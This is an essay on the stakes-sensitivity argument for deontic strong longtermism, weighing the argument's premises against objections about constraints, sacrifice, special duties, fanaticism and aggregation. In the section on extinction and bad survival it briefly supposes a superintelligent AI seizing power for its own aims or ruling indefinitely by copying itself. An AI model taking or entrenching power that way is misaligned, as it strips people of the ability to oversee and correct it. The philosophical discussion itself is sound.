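# The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument for Deontic Strong Longtermism

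## The argument and the gap it is meant to close

Longtermism is the view that we should take particular care that the far future goes well. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. The best-known case for the stronger view comes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who circulated it as a working paper in 2019, revised it in 2021 and published it in a book in 2025. Their case is mainly about value. They argue that because the future could contain vastly more people than the present, the options that do the most good today are those that improve the future's prospects. Near the end they ask whether anyone has a duty to choose those options, and they answer with the stakes-sensitivity argument. They mean it to persuade people who reject consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which one ought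 always to do whatever has the best results.

### Best and obligatory

Philosophers use *axiological* for claims about how good or bad outcomes and options are, and *deontic* for claims about what one ought, may or must not do. Consequentialists hold that one ought to choose the best option. For everyone else there is a gap between the two kinds of claim, because they can accept an axiological claim and still reject the deontic claim that seems to come with it. *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen's critical reply to the 2019 paper, gives the two usual grounds for doing so.

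One is a side-constraint, a moral rule that forbids a kind of act even when the act would have better results. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out the organs. The outcome may well be better, since one person would die instead of five, but most people still think the surgeon must not do it.

The other is a prerogative, a permission to favour one's own interests or projects over the best outcome. If I gave a kidney to a stranger, the stranger might gain many years of life and I would lose some weeks to surgery and recovery. The donation would probably make the world better, but few people think I act wrongly if I keep the kidney.

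A constraint makes the best option wrong, while a prerogative makes it optional. Either one blocks the step from "this is best" to "you ought to do it", so an argument for a duty to the far future has to address both.

### The two theses

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state two separate theses about the most important decisions people face today. *Axiological strong longtermism* (ASL) is the thesis that every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. *Deontic strong longtermism* (DSL) is the thesis that one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

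The far future begins a surprisingly long time after the decision; Greaves and MacAskill suggest 100 years. They measure benefits against a baseline in which the money or time in question goes to waste. "Near-best" means proportionally close to the largest available benefit.

Greaves and MacAskill derive ASL from a claim they call the benefit ratio. Let *N* be the largest expected benefit that any available option brings to the near future, and let *F* be the largest that any option brings to the far future without net harm to the near future. Suppose that *F* is at least ten times *N*. The greatest overall benefit available is at least *F*, so any option with at least 90% of that benefit has an overall benefit of at least 0.9*F*. At most *N* of this can fall in the near future, and *N* is at most 0.1*F*. So at least 0.8*F* falls in the far future, and the option's far-future benefits are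 at least eight times its near-future ones. Showing that the option also comes within 20% of the best for the far future requires first excluding any options that harm the near future on balance, a restriction that Greaves and MacAskill regard as innocuous.

The result is purely comparative. Someone who accepts ASL can believe, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that buying bednets against malaria does a great deal of good. They claim that the good available in the far future is many times greater.

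Both theses are *ex ante*, meaning that they concern options as judged by the probabilities at the time of decision, regardless of what happens afterwards. A person who declines a bad bet has chosen well even if the bet would have paid. ASL therefore ranks options by their ex ante value. This may be expected value, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, but ASL does not presuppose that. The "ought" in DSL is likewise the one that guides action, and it depends on the degrees of belief that the decision-maker ought to have.

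Restricting the thesis to the most important decisions makes it easier to defend but also narrower. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind a society deciding how to spend money with no restriction as to cause, an individual deciding the same thing, and an individual choosing a career. They say that if ASL holds of these, strong longtermism follows even if ASL holds of no other decisions. In 2019 they had spoken more broadly of "a wide class of decision situations". Hayden Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, observes that DSL might cover only charitable donations and other altruistic efforts, where it does not conflict with common non-consequentialist principles. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise regard the standard arguments as establishing only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

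### From value to duty

The stakes-sensitivity argument has two premises. Greaves and MacAskill use *axiological stakes* to mean, roughly, how much better the best available options are than the others.

P1. If the axiological stakes of a choice are very high, no serious side-constraint applies, and the chooser's prerogatives are comparatively minor, then the chooser ought to take a near-best option.

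P2. The most important decisions facing people today meet all three of those conditions.

Conclusion. In the most important decisions today, one ought to take a near-best option.

The reasoning is valid, because under P1 any choice that meets the conditions carries a duty, and under P2 certain choices meet them. The conclusion does not yet mention the far future, but ASL adds that every near-best option is near-best for the far future. So if one ought to take a near-best option, anyone who takes an option that is not near-best for the far future has failed to do what they ought, which gives the first clause of DSL. The second clause follows in the same way, because under ASL every near-best option also does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

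On this derivation, DSL states a necessary condition for choosing rightly, not a sufficient one. An option could in principle be near-best for the far future but do so much damage in the meantime that it was not near-best overall, and choosing it would not satisfy the duty in the conclusion.

ASL also does not imply that the stakes are very high, which is a further claim made in P2. ASL compares benefits with one another, and such a comparison could hold in a choice where very little was at stake in total.

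Elliott Thornley, in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, restates P1 more plainly. When some actions have effects much better than all others, require comparatively little personal sacrifice and violate no serious moral constraint, we should perform one of them. In *The moral case for long-term thinking* (2021), a chapter for a wider readership, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley conclude that morality requires us to take up longtermist efforts because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small.

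### A more guarded premise

The first version of the argument, in the 2019 paper also called *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, was bolder. Its first premise, about value, was that the options best for the very long run are enormously better overall than even the options best for the short run. Its second premise was moral. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that in choices with very high stakes, the constraints and prerogatives that non-consequentialists believe in "tend to be outweighed", and one ought simply to take the best option. Mogensen calls this second premise the Stakes Principle.

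The 2021 premise, P1, is weaker than the Stakes Principle. According to the Stakes Principle, high stakes tend to overpower constraints and prerogatives, whereas P1 applies only where no serious constraint is present. The belief that torture is wrong whatever the consequences seems to conflict with the Stakes Principle, under which a large enough good would generally outweigh the constraint. The belief is compatible with P1, which doesn't apply to a choice between torturing and not torturing. Greaves and MacAskill use this example, and add that one may perhaps always save the life of one's own child. They also changed the requirement from choosing the best option to choosing a near-best one.

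Greaves and MacAskill rely on the same allowance for absolute prohibitions when they ask whether their view could justify atrocities. They think that even if the French Revolution did long-term good by making the world more liberal and democratic, this would not justify the guillotine. Their first reason is that something close to an absolute ban becomes much more plausible with constraints as serious as the one against killing. Their second is that in almost all cases some other route leads to a similar amount of long-term good without the crime. France, for example, could have had liberal democracy without the Terror. The second reason is a generalisation about history and politics, and a reader may doubt that it always holds. P1 does not depend on it, because a choice that involves mass killing does not meet the premise's conditions.

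The 2019 paper already contained the material for the newer premise, in a reply to an objection. The objection was that certain prerogatives might be absolute, so that nobody ever has to give up their own life or live on two dollars a day. Greaves and MacAskill replied that the real choices are milder: whether to switch careers, live somewhat more frugally, or send a donation to one place or another. In 2021 they built that reply into the argument. Defending P2 now requires showing that real decisions involve no serious constraints or weighty prerogatives, as well as that the stakes are high.

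The book version appears in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which also includes chapters by critics of the deontic thesis. The argument seems unchanged, though the evidence is indirect. The philosopher Richard Chappell quotes P1 in exactly its 2021 words in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, his reply to one of those critics, Charlotte Unruh. P1 is the premise they disagree about, and Chappell calls it "extremely modest". Moderate deontologists, who believe in side-constraints without thinking them absolute, already accept that high enough stakes can override even the most serious ones. P1 is weaker than that, and Chappell points out that even an absolutist could accept it.

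### The case for P1

Greaves and MacAskill support the premise mainly with cases. The first is Kant's view that one should not lie even if a friend's life depends on it. People commonly object that Kant ignores how much is at stake. If they are right, at least the constraint against lying gives way when the good to be gained is large enough. That fits P1, which excludes only serious constraints and so implies that minor ones yield. But the good in this example is one person's life, and that person is a friend, so the example is no guide to whether a large total made up in some other way would also override a constraint.

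Greaves and MacAskill use war as evidence about prerogatives. People may ordinarily buy luxuries, live with their families and keep out of danger, but Greaves and MacAskill think these permissions quite plausibly lapse in an emergency such as a war. The 2019 paper gives a fuller example, in which someone living in Britain during the Second World War would have had a duty to live far more frugally, to part from family and to take significant risks "because the axiological stakes are so high". Most readers will agree that there was such a duty, but this explanation of it is less secure. Wartime citizens also owe something to neighbours who are making the same sacrifices, and they are resisting an aggressor. A non-consequentialist could therefore base the duty on fairness or on defence against wrongdoing, and would then have no reason to expect it wherever the stakes are equally high.

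Another consideration is Thomas Nagel's observation that public morality tends to be more consequentialist than private morality. For example, we expect a finance minister to weigh totals in a way that would be odd in a parent. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that this is partly because more is usually at stake in government policy. They acknowledge that Nagel emphasised a different explanation, so the observation lends P1 only modest support.

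They also note that P1 closely resembles a famous principle of Peter Singer's. In 1972 Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. In *Moral Limits on the Demands of Beneficence?*, Richard Arneson reports Singer's more demanding version, that one ought to prevent a significant bad whenever one can do so without giving up anything of *comparable* moral importance. Singer's example is a small child drowning in a pond. A passerby ought to wade in, and the same reasoning is meant to show that people in rich countries ought to help the distant poor.

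Under both principles, we have a duty to do a great good when it requires only a small sacrifice. But Singer's principle requires us to prevent something very bad, whereas P1 requires us to choose a near-best option. Suppose a donor with a fixed sum can either cure a hundred people of a painful disease or do something a thousand times better. Curing the hundred prevents something very bad. Under Singer's weaker principle, the donor has no clear duty to choose the better option instead, since that would mean abandoning the hundred, which is surely a morally significant loss. Under P1, if its other conditions hold, curing the hundred is wrong. Singer's stronger principle is closer to P1, because a hundred cures may not be of comparable importance to something a thousand times better.

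Even then, the better option might be better because it improves lives that are already good or adds happy lives to the world, without preventing anything very bad. The conviction that one must save the drowning child does not automatically carry over to such cases. Defenders of a limited duty of beneficence dispute that better outcomes generate duties in this general way.

### If there is no such thing as "the good"

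Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that nothing is simply good. Things are good *for* someone, or good as things of a kind, as a knife is good for cutting, but no world is simply better than another. On this view there is no axiology, and therefore no ASL and no axiological stakes. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument as stated would be irrelevant to anyone who holds this view.

They reply that Thomson's followers must still explain why minor constraints and prerogatives give way when a huge amount is at stake, because this needs explaining whether or not one believes in the good. They expect any such explanation to lead to similar conclusions by similar arguments.

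The first half of the reply is persuasive, but the second half is a prediction. A follower of Thomson would presumably explain the wartime case by what is good or bad for particular people, such as the neighbours whom a sacrifice protects. That explanation need not cover people who do not yet exist and whose existence depends on what we choose. Greaves and MacAskill find it more plausible to resist P1 by keeping axiology and denying that every kind of value bears on what we ought to do.

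### What "high stakes" means

Mogensen grants that the Stakes Principle is plausible on its face. We think of moral considerations as weights on a pair of scales, and adding enough weight to one side will always tip them. But "the axiological stakes are high" can mean two things, and Mogensen finds problems with both.

"High stakes" might mean that the value at stake is great enough to outweigh constraints and prerogatives. The principle is then true by definition but useless. We would have to know already that a decision's value outweighs them before we could tell that its stakes are high, and the principle was supposed to help us discover whether it does. Someone who doubted that we have strong duties to the far future would deny that the stakes are high.

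Or it might mean that a lot of value is at stake. This is vague, as Mogensen concedes, but it has content and can be tested by counterexample. A counterexample would be a choice in which the value at stake can grow without limit but no duty to bring it about ever arises. Mogensen's example compares one person's severe pain with a trivial pleasure for an ever larger number of people.

Mogensen raised this dilemma for the 2019 wording, but it also applies to the 2021 revision. If "very high" stakes are whatever stakes suffice to create a duty, P1 is as empty as the older principle was on the same reading. P1 also becomes circular if a prerogative counts as "comparatively minor" whenever the good at stake outweighs it. So P1 has to be about large amounts of value, and about prerogatives that are minor by some independent measure, such as how much the agent would lose by giving them up.

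On this reading, critics can no longer object with cases that involve killing or ruinous sacrifice, because P1 does not apply to those cases. But P1 is easier to refute than the 2019 Stakes Principle in another respect. The Stakes Principle concerned only what *tends* to happen at high stakes, so it could survive an exception. P1 covers every case that meets its conditions, so a single clear one in which one may still decline the near-best option would refute it.

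## Do decisions about existential risk meet the argument's conditions?

P1 implies a duty only when its three conditions hold, so its practical importance depends on P2, the claim that today's most important decisions meet those conditions. Greaves and MacAskill's main evidence for P2 comes from decisions about existential risk, which Greaves and Tarsney define as the risk of human extinction or of another irreversible outcome that would be similarly bad.

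### How much is at stake

Greaves and MacAskill compare what $100 can do for the near future and for the far future. Their near-future example is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. For the far future, they multiply the reduction in risk that $100 buys by the number of future lives at stake.

Nobody knows how many future lives to expect, so the argument uses three estimates. The smallest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century, and never creates conscious machines. The middle estimate, 10¹⁸, could come from a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the Solar System. The main estimate, 10²⁴, would result from a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same outcome.

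Their most important example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that it causes a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion reduces existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. $1 billion is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 reduces the risk by 1 in a trillion. The first row of the table shows this reduction multiplied by each of the three estimates.

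| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The pandemic row is based on a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction from a pandemic over the next century, and on the assumption that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by a hundredth. The asteroid row is based on the assumption that $1.2 billion would pay for finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 km across. The chance that one of them hits the Earth this century is about 1 in 150 million, and Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that such an impact would end humanity at 1%. They think advance warning would reduce that danger by a twentieth.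 Both kinds of spending do better than bednets on the two larger estimates and worse on the smallest, though pandemic spending does only slightly worse.

On the smallest estimate, then, the case rests on AI, where Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence. A survey they cite gives the 0.1% risk some support, since the median answer among 352 AI researchers was 5%. The 1% effect of spending $1 billion is their own guess. Still, 100 lives is 4,000 times the bednet figure, so the two assumptions would together have to be too optimistic by that factor before bednets matched AI safety work. Greaves and MacAskill consider a pessimist who replaces both the 0.1% and the 1% with 0.001%. On the smallest future, $100 of AI safety work would then save only 0.001 lives. They call this combination of views unreasonable but acknowledge that this is contentious. In defending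 P2, they claim high stakes "at least" on their two larger estimates.

A sceptic may prefer the smallest estimate because the others involve settling space. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* answers that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, unless some opposite possibility cancels it. For example, a 1% chance that the 10²⁴ estimate is right adds 10²² lives to the expected total, however small the future is otherwise. The arithmetic is correct, but the stakes then depend on a possibility the sceptic thinks very unlikely, and some people distrust expected value in such cases.

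All these inputs date from 2021, including the assumption that few others were funding the work. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial, and they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects. They wrote that Open Philanthropy was then the only major foundation focusing on AI safety and policy, and that it spent under $30 million a year on them. One research organisation has since announced that it secured more than $30 million for itself (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists several other funders, although the former Open Philanthropy remains the largest by far.

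How much this growth matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Greaves and Tarsney discuss a logarithmic model, in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so if the field's budget grew tenfold, $100 would do about a tenth as much good. On the smallest estimate of the future population, it would still save about ten lives in expectation, 400 times as many as $100 spent on bednets.

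### Extinction and bad survival

Many effects of our actions fade or become impossible to predict over time. Greaves and MacAskill focus on outcomes that would last once they began. One is extinction, since humanity would not evolve again. Another is a civilisation under the permanent control of a bad ruler, and they describe two ways AI could cause this. A superintelligent system might seize power to pursue its own aims, or a dictator might use such a system to crush all opposition, then hand power to it so that the regime's ideology outlived him. The system would not age and could copy itself, so its rule might last as long as civilisation did.

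Preventing extinction is enormously valuable if it is good that more happy people come to exist. Many philosophers deny that this is good. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and extinction leaves no later people for whom it could be worse. Others suspect that the future will contain more misery than happiness, in which case preventing extinction could do more harm than good.

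Both groups can still want to prevent a permanent tyranny, because a vast population will exist whether or not the tyrant wins, and the tyranny would affect only how well those people live. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think that this part of their case holds on most views in population ethics. The exceptions are views on which we cannot compare two futures at all if different people live in them.

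However, someone with a person-affecting view who relies on bad survival must set aside the pandemic and asteroid figures, which concern only extinction, and depend on AI, for which the evidence is weakest. They also cannot use the whole AI figure of 0.1%, because it covers any AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They would need to know how much of it comes from futures in which a large population survives and lives badly.

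### Four decisions

High stakes satisfy only one of P1's conditions. Greaves and MacAskill discuss the other two, about constraints and prerogatives, by looking at four decisions.

The easiest case is a donor, whom Greaves and MacAskill call Shivani, who has already decided how much to give and is choosing between causes. Giving to AI safety costs her the same as giving to bednets, and she violates no constraint by passing over a charity unless she has promised it the money. She may feel more attached to one of the causes, but giving it up would be a small sacrifice by any independent measure.

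A choice of career can involve a larger sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of Adam, a graduate who could train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They accept that he may lose something by choosing AI safety, but they think the loss is nowhere near the kind that morality could never require. That seems right about Adam, who would be working to help other people in either job, but it is less clearly right about a gifted cellist who would have to abandon music.

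They consider two further decisions less clear: how much an individual should give away in total, and how much a society should spend on the far future instead of on people alive now. They say that neither has to involve a serious constraint, but both could call for very large sacrifices.

### How much sacrifice?

Suppose each extra dollar I give does about as much good as the last. If I give away 10% of my income, I do about a tenth of the good I could do by giving all of it, which is far from the best available. So if P1 and P2 held for this decision, I would have to give away nearly everything.

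Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is an absolute cap on the sacrifice morality can require, society today and most people in rich countries are nowhere near it. This is a good reason to think that we ought to do much more than we do, but it doesn't show that P2 is true of this decision. If the cap were 20% of my income, the near-best options would require far more than that, and I would have a weighty prerogative to refuse them. A defender could repair the argument by discarding the options above the cap and requiring a near-best option from the rest. The resulting duty would be weaker than the one in the argument's conclusion, but still substantial.

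The cap must be absolute, because softer limits fail when this many lives are at stake. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that philosophers have discussed demanding duties with today's poor in mind, and that their usual ways of moderating those duties fail when the beneficiaries are future people. One way is to let each of us give extra weight to our own interests, but to favour myself over the far future, I would have to count my life about a hundred million times as much as a future one. Another is to ask each person only for the share they would bear if everyone did their part. But "everyone" includes later generations. If they too will work to protect civilisation, the future is likely to be longer and better, so protecting it now does more good and my fair share goes up.

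The same problem arises for whole societies. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a world that spends 0.001% of its GDP on reducing existential risk, with logarithmic returns to both this spending and present consumption. If an extra dollar spent on risk does ten times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, the best level of spending is less than 1% of GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which leaves each person roughly $3,600 a year to live on. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI was 4,000 times their figure for bednets, even on the smallest future. If we treat bednets as no better than cash for the poorest and use 4,000 in this model, the best level of spending is 50% of GDP.

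Spending on that scale might be less grim than it sounds. Greaves and Tarsney describe two worlds. In one, most people work on preventing catastrophes and live on rice and beans. In the other, direct work on the risks soon has diminishing returns, and the next best protection is good government, education and general prosperity. They find the first less plausible, partly because real people would burn out or rebel.

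In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) still object that a prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to guide policy. They add that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If so, governments have good reason to spend more whether or not P2 is true of them.

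### Wrongdoing for the sake of the future

Greaves and MacAskill reply that there is almost always an innocent alternative to committing an atrocity. This reply is weaker when the wrongdoing would raise money. For example, an accountant who could embezzle $1 billion for AI safety has no honest option that does nearly as much good.

The defence then depends entirely on their other reply, the near-absolute ban on serious wrongs. If the constraint against embezzlement is serious, P1 doesn't apply to the accountant's choice. It therefore doesn't require the accountant to steal, but it also gives no guidance about where the accountant's honest savings should go. The sensible repair, similar to the one for the cap on sacrifice, is to remove the forbidden options first and then ask which of the remaining ones are near-best.

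### Duties to people alive now

Parents owe care to their children, and governments owe protection to their citizens. These are special duties, owed to particular people because of a relationship with them. They differ from constraints because they can require acts as well as forbid them, and from prerogatives because the agent may not simply waive them. P1 has no condition about special duties, so as worded it could require someone to neglect one whenever the stakes were high enough, unless we read "side-constraints" broadly enough to include special duties.

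Chappell's *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* treats special relationships as a source of further reasons that don't change our impartial reasons to do good. Even if that is right, a further reason can still outweigh an impartial one. P1 therefore seems to need a fourth condition, that no weighty special duty conflicts with our impartial reasons, and P2 would have to include the claim that today's decisions meet it.

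Some philosophers argue that we owe more to our contemporaries simply because they are our contemporaries. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) imagines someone in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought the person in the bunker should stop the first. Lloyd concludes that nearness in time strengthens the duty to save, much as friendship does, and that we are sometimes *required* to save the smaller number.

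Lloyd then applies this view to charity. A gift of $3,500 can save about one life through bednets. By one optimistic estimate, spending the same sum on reducing extinction risk from biotechnology could add 500 future lives in expectation. Bednets take priority if our duty to each far-future person is less than about 1/500 as strong as our duty to someone today, which Lloyd finds reasonably plausible. Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures give thresholds that are much harder to meet, 1 in 4,000 on the smallest estimate of the future's size and 1 in 40 million on the middle one. Lloyd also holds that the duty weakens for people further in the future but levels off above zero, so a large enough future will always outweigh the present.

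Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, sees the same weakness in most appeals to special ties. Kinship, gratitude and friendship give us reason to favour some people over strangers, but we also owe strangers a good deal, and the chance to help a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost anything.

Riedener offers two other reasons to favour contemporaries. The first is authenticity. Someone who has lost their sense of taste can praise a soup, but the praise is hollow because they cannot appreciate what is good about it. Life in a million years will probably contain goods that we cannot imagine, so our efforts to promote them would be similarly hollow. The second is meaning. The good I do adds more meaning to my life if it expresses my character and talents than if it results from a long chain of accidents. Riedener concedes that large enough numbers of future people would outweigh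 any fixed discount, and suggests that at some point contemporaries take priority however many future people are at stake.

These considerations apply to a person's life as a whole. Riedener accepts that we should do much more for the far future than we do now, and that even quite considerable efforts would not make our lives inauthentic. Riedener rules out a duty to make *every* decision for the sake of the far future. Shivani therefore has little excuse on these grounds for not giving her donation to AI safety.

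The conflict between present and future people may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.008 of these lives in expectation, about a third as many as bednets would. If the risk were 5%, as in the survey, and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, $100 would save 0.4 lives in expectation, sixteen times as many as bednets would. Even someone who cared only about people alive today might then choose AI safety.

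Special duties are most difficult for P2 when the decision-maker is a government. Shivani is choosing between helping strangers in malarial regions and helping strangers in the future, and she probably has no special tie to either group. A government spends its citizens' taxes and owes those citizens particular things, such as pensions and policing, so it cannot simply treat them as some of the many people it might help.

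### Very small probabilities

A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives has a thousand times the expected value of saving a thousand lives for certain, but it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if it requires us to give up a near-certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a large enough one. If the right theory is not fanatical, the stakes in some decisions about existential risk may be much lower than the table suggests. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

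The first reply is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas describe a series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit and ends with a tiny chance of a vast one. At each step, the chance falls very slightly and the prize becomes much better. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must, at some step, refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize.

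Their other answer is that society's chances of making a difference are not so tiny. If $1 billion reduces existential risk by 1 in 100,000, that probability is well above some that people take seriously in daily life. For example, cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet.

Greaves and MacAskill find the individual case less clear. A gift of $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so it reduces the risk by only 1 in 10 billion. (Their text has $10 billion here, which would make it 1 in 100 billion, but their answer fits the $1 billion they use elsewhere.) The closest everyday comparison they can find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people do it for that reason. They are inclined to trust our judgement about society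 and distrust our intuitions about very low probabilities. One reason to agree with them is that $1 billion is just 100,000 gifts of $10,000, so anyone who thinks that society ought to spend the money but that individuals need not contribute has to explain why each person could reasonably dismiss their own part.

The worry about tiny probabilities is thus most serious for a private donor like Shivani, whose decision otherwise fits P2 best. A government can largely avoid this worry, but it faces harder questions about sacrifice and special duties. The decision of a very large foundation with a fixed budget may come closest to meeting every condition, since the foundation can spend $1 billion without any personal sacrifice and may have no special duties to the people it could help.

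## Can many small chances of benefit add up to a duty?

Suppose P2 is true of a large foundation's decision. Whether the foundation has a duty to the far future then depends on P1, which implies that a large enough total of good creates a duty, however small each person's share is. Many philosophers deny this. They hold that one person's urgent need can take priority over small benefits to any number of others. Longtermist work seems to offer each person only a small chance of a benefit, so one person's urgent need might take priority over it too.

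### Adding up claims

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, introduces the problem with a choice. You can save one person from a very serious harm, or save each person in a group from a less serious one. Could the group be large enough that you should save it instead?

Defenders of full aggregation hold that enough people facing a smaller harm can always outweigh one person facing a larger harm. They add up the claims on each side. A claim is a person's moral case for getting help, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. Defenders of no aggregation hold that numbers can never outweigh the larger harm, because we should always meet the strongest single claim. Defenders of partial aggregation hold that it depends on how close the two harms are in severity. On this view, enough people who would each lose a limb can outweigh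 one person who would die, but no number of people with headaches can. Heikkinen calls any view short of full aggregation *anti-aggregative*.

Under full aggregation, we ought to let someone die if that spares enough people a headache. Francis (2024) points out in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that under no aggregation, we cannot say that preventing a million people from each breaking one leg is more important than preventing one person from breaking both. Partial aggregation avoids both of these awkward results. In Alex Voorhoeve's version, a claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. We should then satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

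### Transmitter Room

The best-known case against full aggregation is T. M. Scanlon's Transmitter Room. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, which has an hour left. Many people think we ought to free him no matter how many viewers would miss the rest of the match.

Mogensen uses this case as a counterexample to the Stakes Principle. If enough people's enjoyment can outweigh the relief of Jones's pain, leaving him there becomes better as the audience grows, but the duty to free him remains.

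The case also counts against P1. With enough viewers, the stakes are very high. Letting the match finish would violate no obvious side-constraint, since we would be failing to rescue Jones, not attacking him. We also give up nothing important either way. So P1 implies that we ought to leave him there. Mogensen adds that the objection needs only the weaker claim that we *may* free Jones.

A defender of the principle could reply that Jones's suffering is always the worse outcome, however large the audience, so the stakes favour freeing him. Mogensen answers with a spectrum argument.

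1. Suppose we could end either Jones's pain or a slightly milder pain that a much larger group is suffering. It would be better to end the group's pain.
2. It would be better still to end a slightly milder pain for an even larger group, and so on, until we reach a vast group of people whose only misfortune is missing an hour of football.
3. "Better than" is transitive: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
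4. So it would be better to spare the vast group than to free Jones.

A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, reject step 3. Most find it very hard to deny.

The same steps seem to show that we *ought* to leave Jones there, since at each step it seems that we ought to help the larger group. Mogensen replies that "ought to do this rather than that" is not transitive, and borrows an example from Johann Frick, who based it on one by Frances Kamm. A train is heading for five people. Consider three possible responses, two at a time:

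- **Divert** the train towards one person, who dies.
- **Wait**, and the five die.
- **Push** that one person into the train's path, which stops it but leaves the person with a life barely worth living.

We ought to divert rather than wait, and we ought to wait rather than push. If "ought" were transitive, we would also have to divert rather than push. But pushing is better than diverting for the one person, who survives, and worse for nobody, so we have no such duty.

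This shows that "ought" can fail to be transitive, but not that it fails in the spectrum of pains, because the failure here comes from a constraint against pushing people, which the spectrum doesn't involve. Partial aggregation would explain a failure in the spectrum. A mild headache is relevant to a slightly worse headache but not to Jones's agony, so we can have a duty to help the larger group at every step without having a duty to help the last group rather than Jones. However, this creates a cycle, because whichever group we help, there is another that we ought to have helped instead. Francis, who assumes partial aggregation, acknowledges that it leads to cycles.

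### Claims under risk

The football fans would each gain something trivial, but someone who escapes an existential catastrophe gains a great deal. A particular donation, however, has only a small chance of preventing the catastrophe. The objection therefore applies to longtermism only if a tiny chance of a great benefit counts as a small benefit.

Frick's vaccine case, which Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out and criticises, brings out two ways of deciding this. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

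- **Vaccine 1** saves every child, but each will have one paralysed leg.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- **Vaccine 3** fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can identify in advance.

If we judge claims *ex ante*, we look at each child's prospects beforehand. A 0.1% risk of death gives a child a weaker complaint than a paralysed leg does, so Vaccine 2 is best. Vaccine 3 is worst, because 1,000 known children are certain to die. If we judge claims *ex post*, we look at the people who will be harmed, whoever they turn out to be. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, as under Vaccine 3, so Vaccine 1 is best and the other two are about equally bad.

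Frick favours the ex ante view. Suppose Ann is the only child, and full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to her in expectation and Vaccine 1 only 8, so we would choose Vaccine 2 for her sake. The same reasoning applies to each of the million children.

In Rüger's objection, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. We must choose whether he kills the hostage in the weakest box or gives the other 25 fairly minor injuries. If we can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one killed, and on Rüger's numbers, allowing the killing is in everyone's ex ante interest. Rüger sees no reason why being unable to see into the boxes should make it right to let someone die.

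### What $1 billion buys

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on bednets saves about 250,000 lives, while the same amount spent on AI safety work cuts existential risk by 1 in 100,000. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, that cut gives each of the 8 billion people alive the same small chance of escaping death, in addition to the much larger expected benefit to future people.

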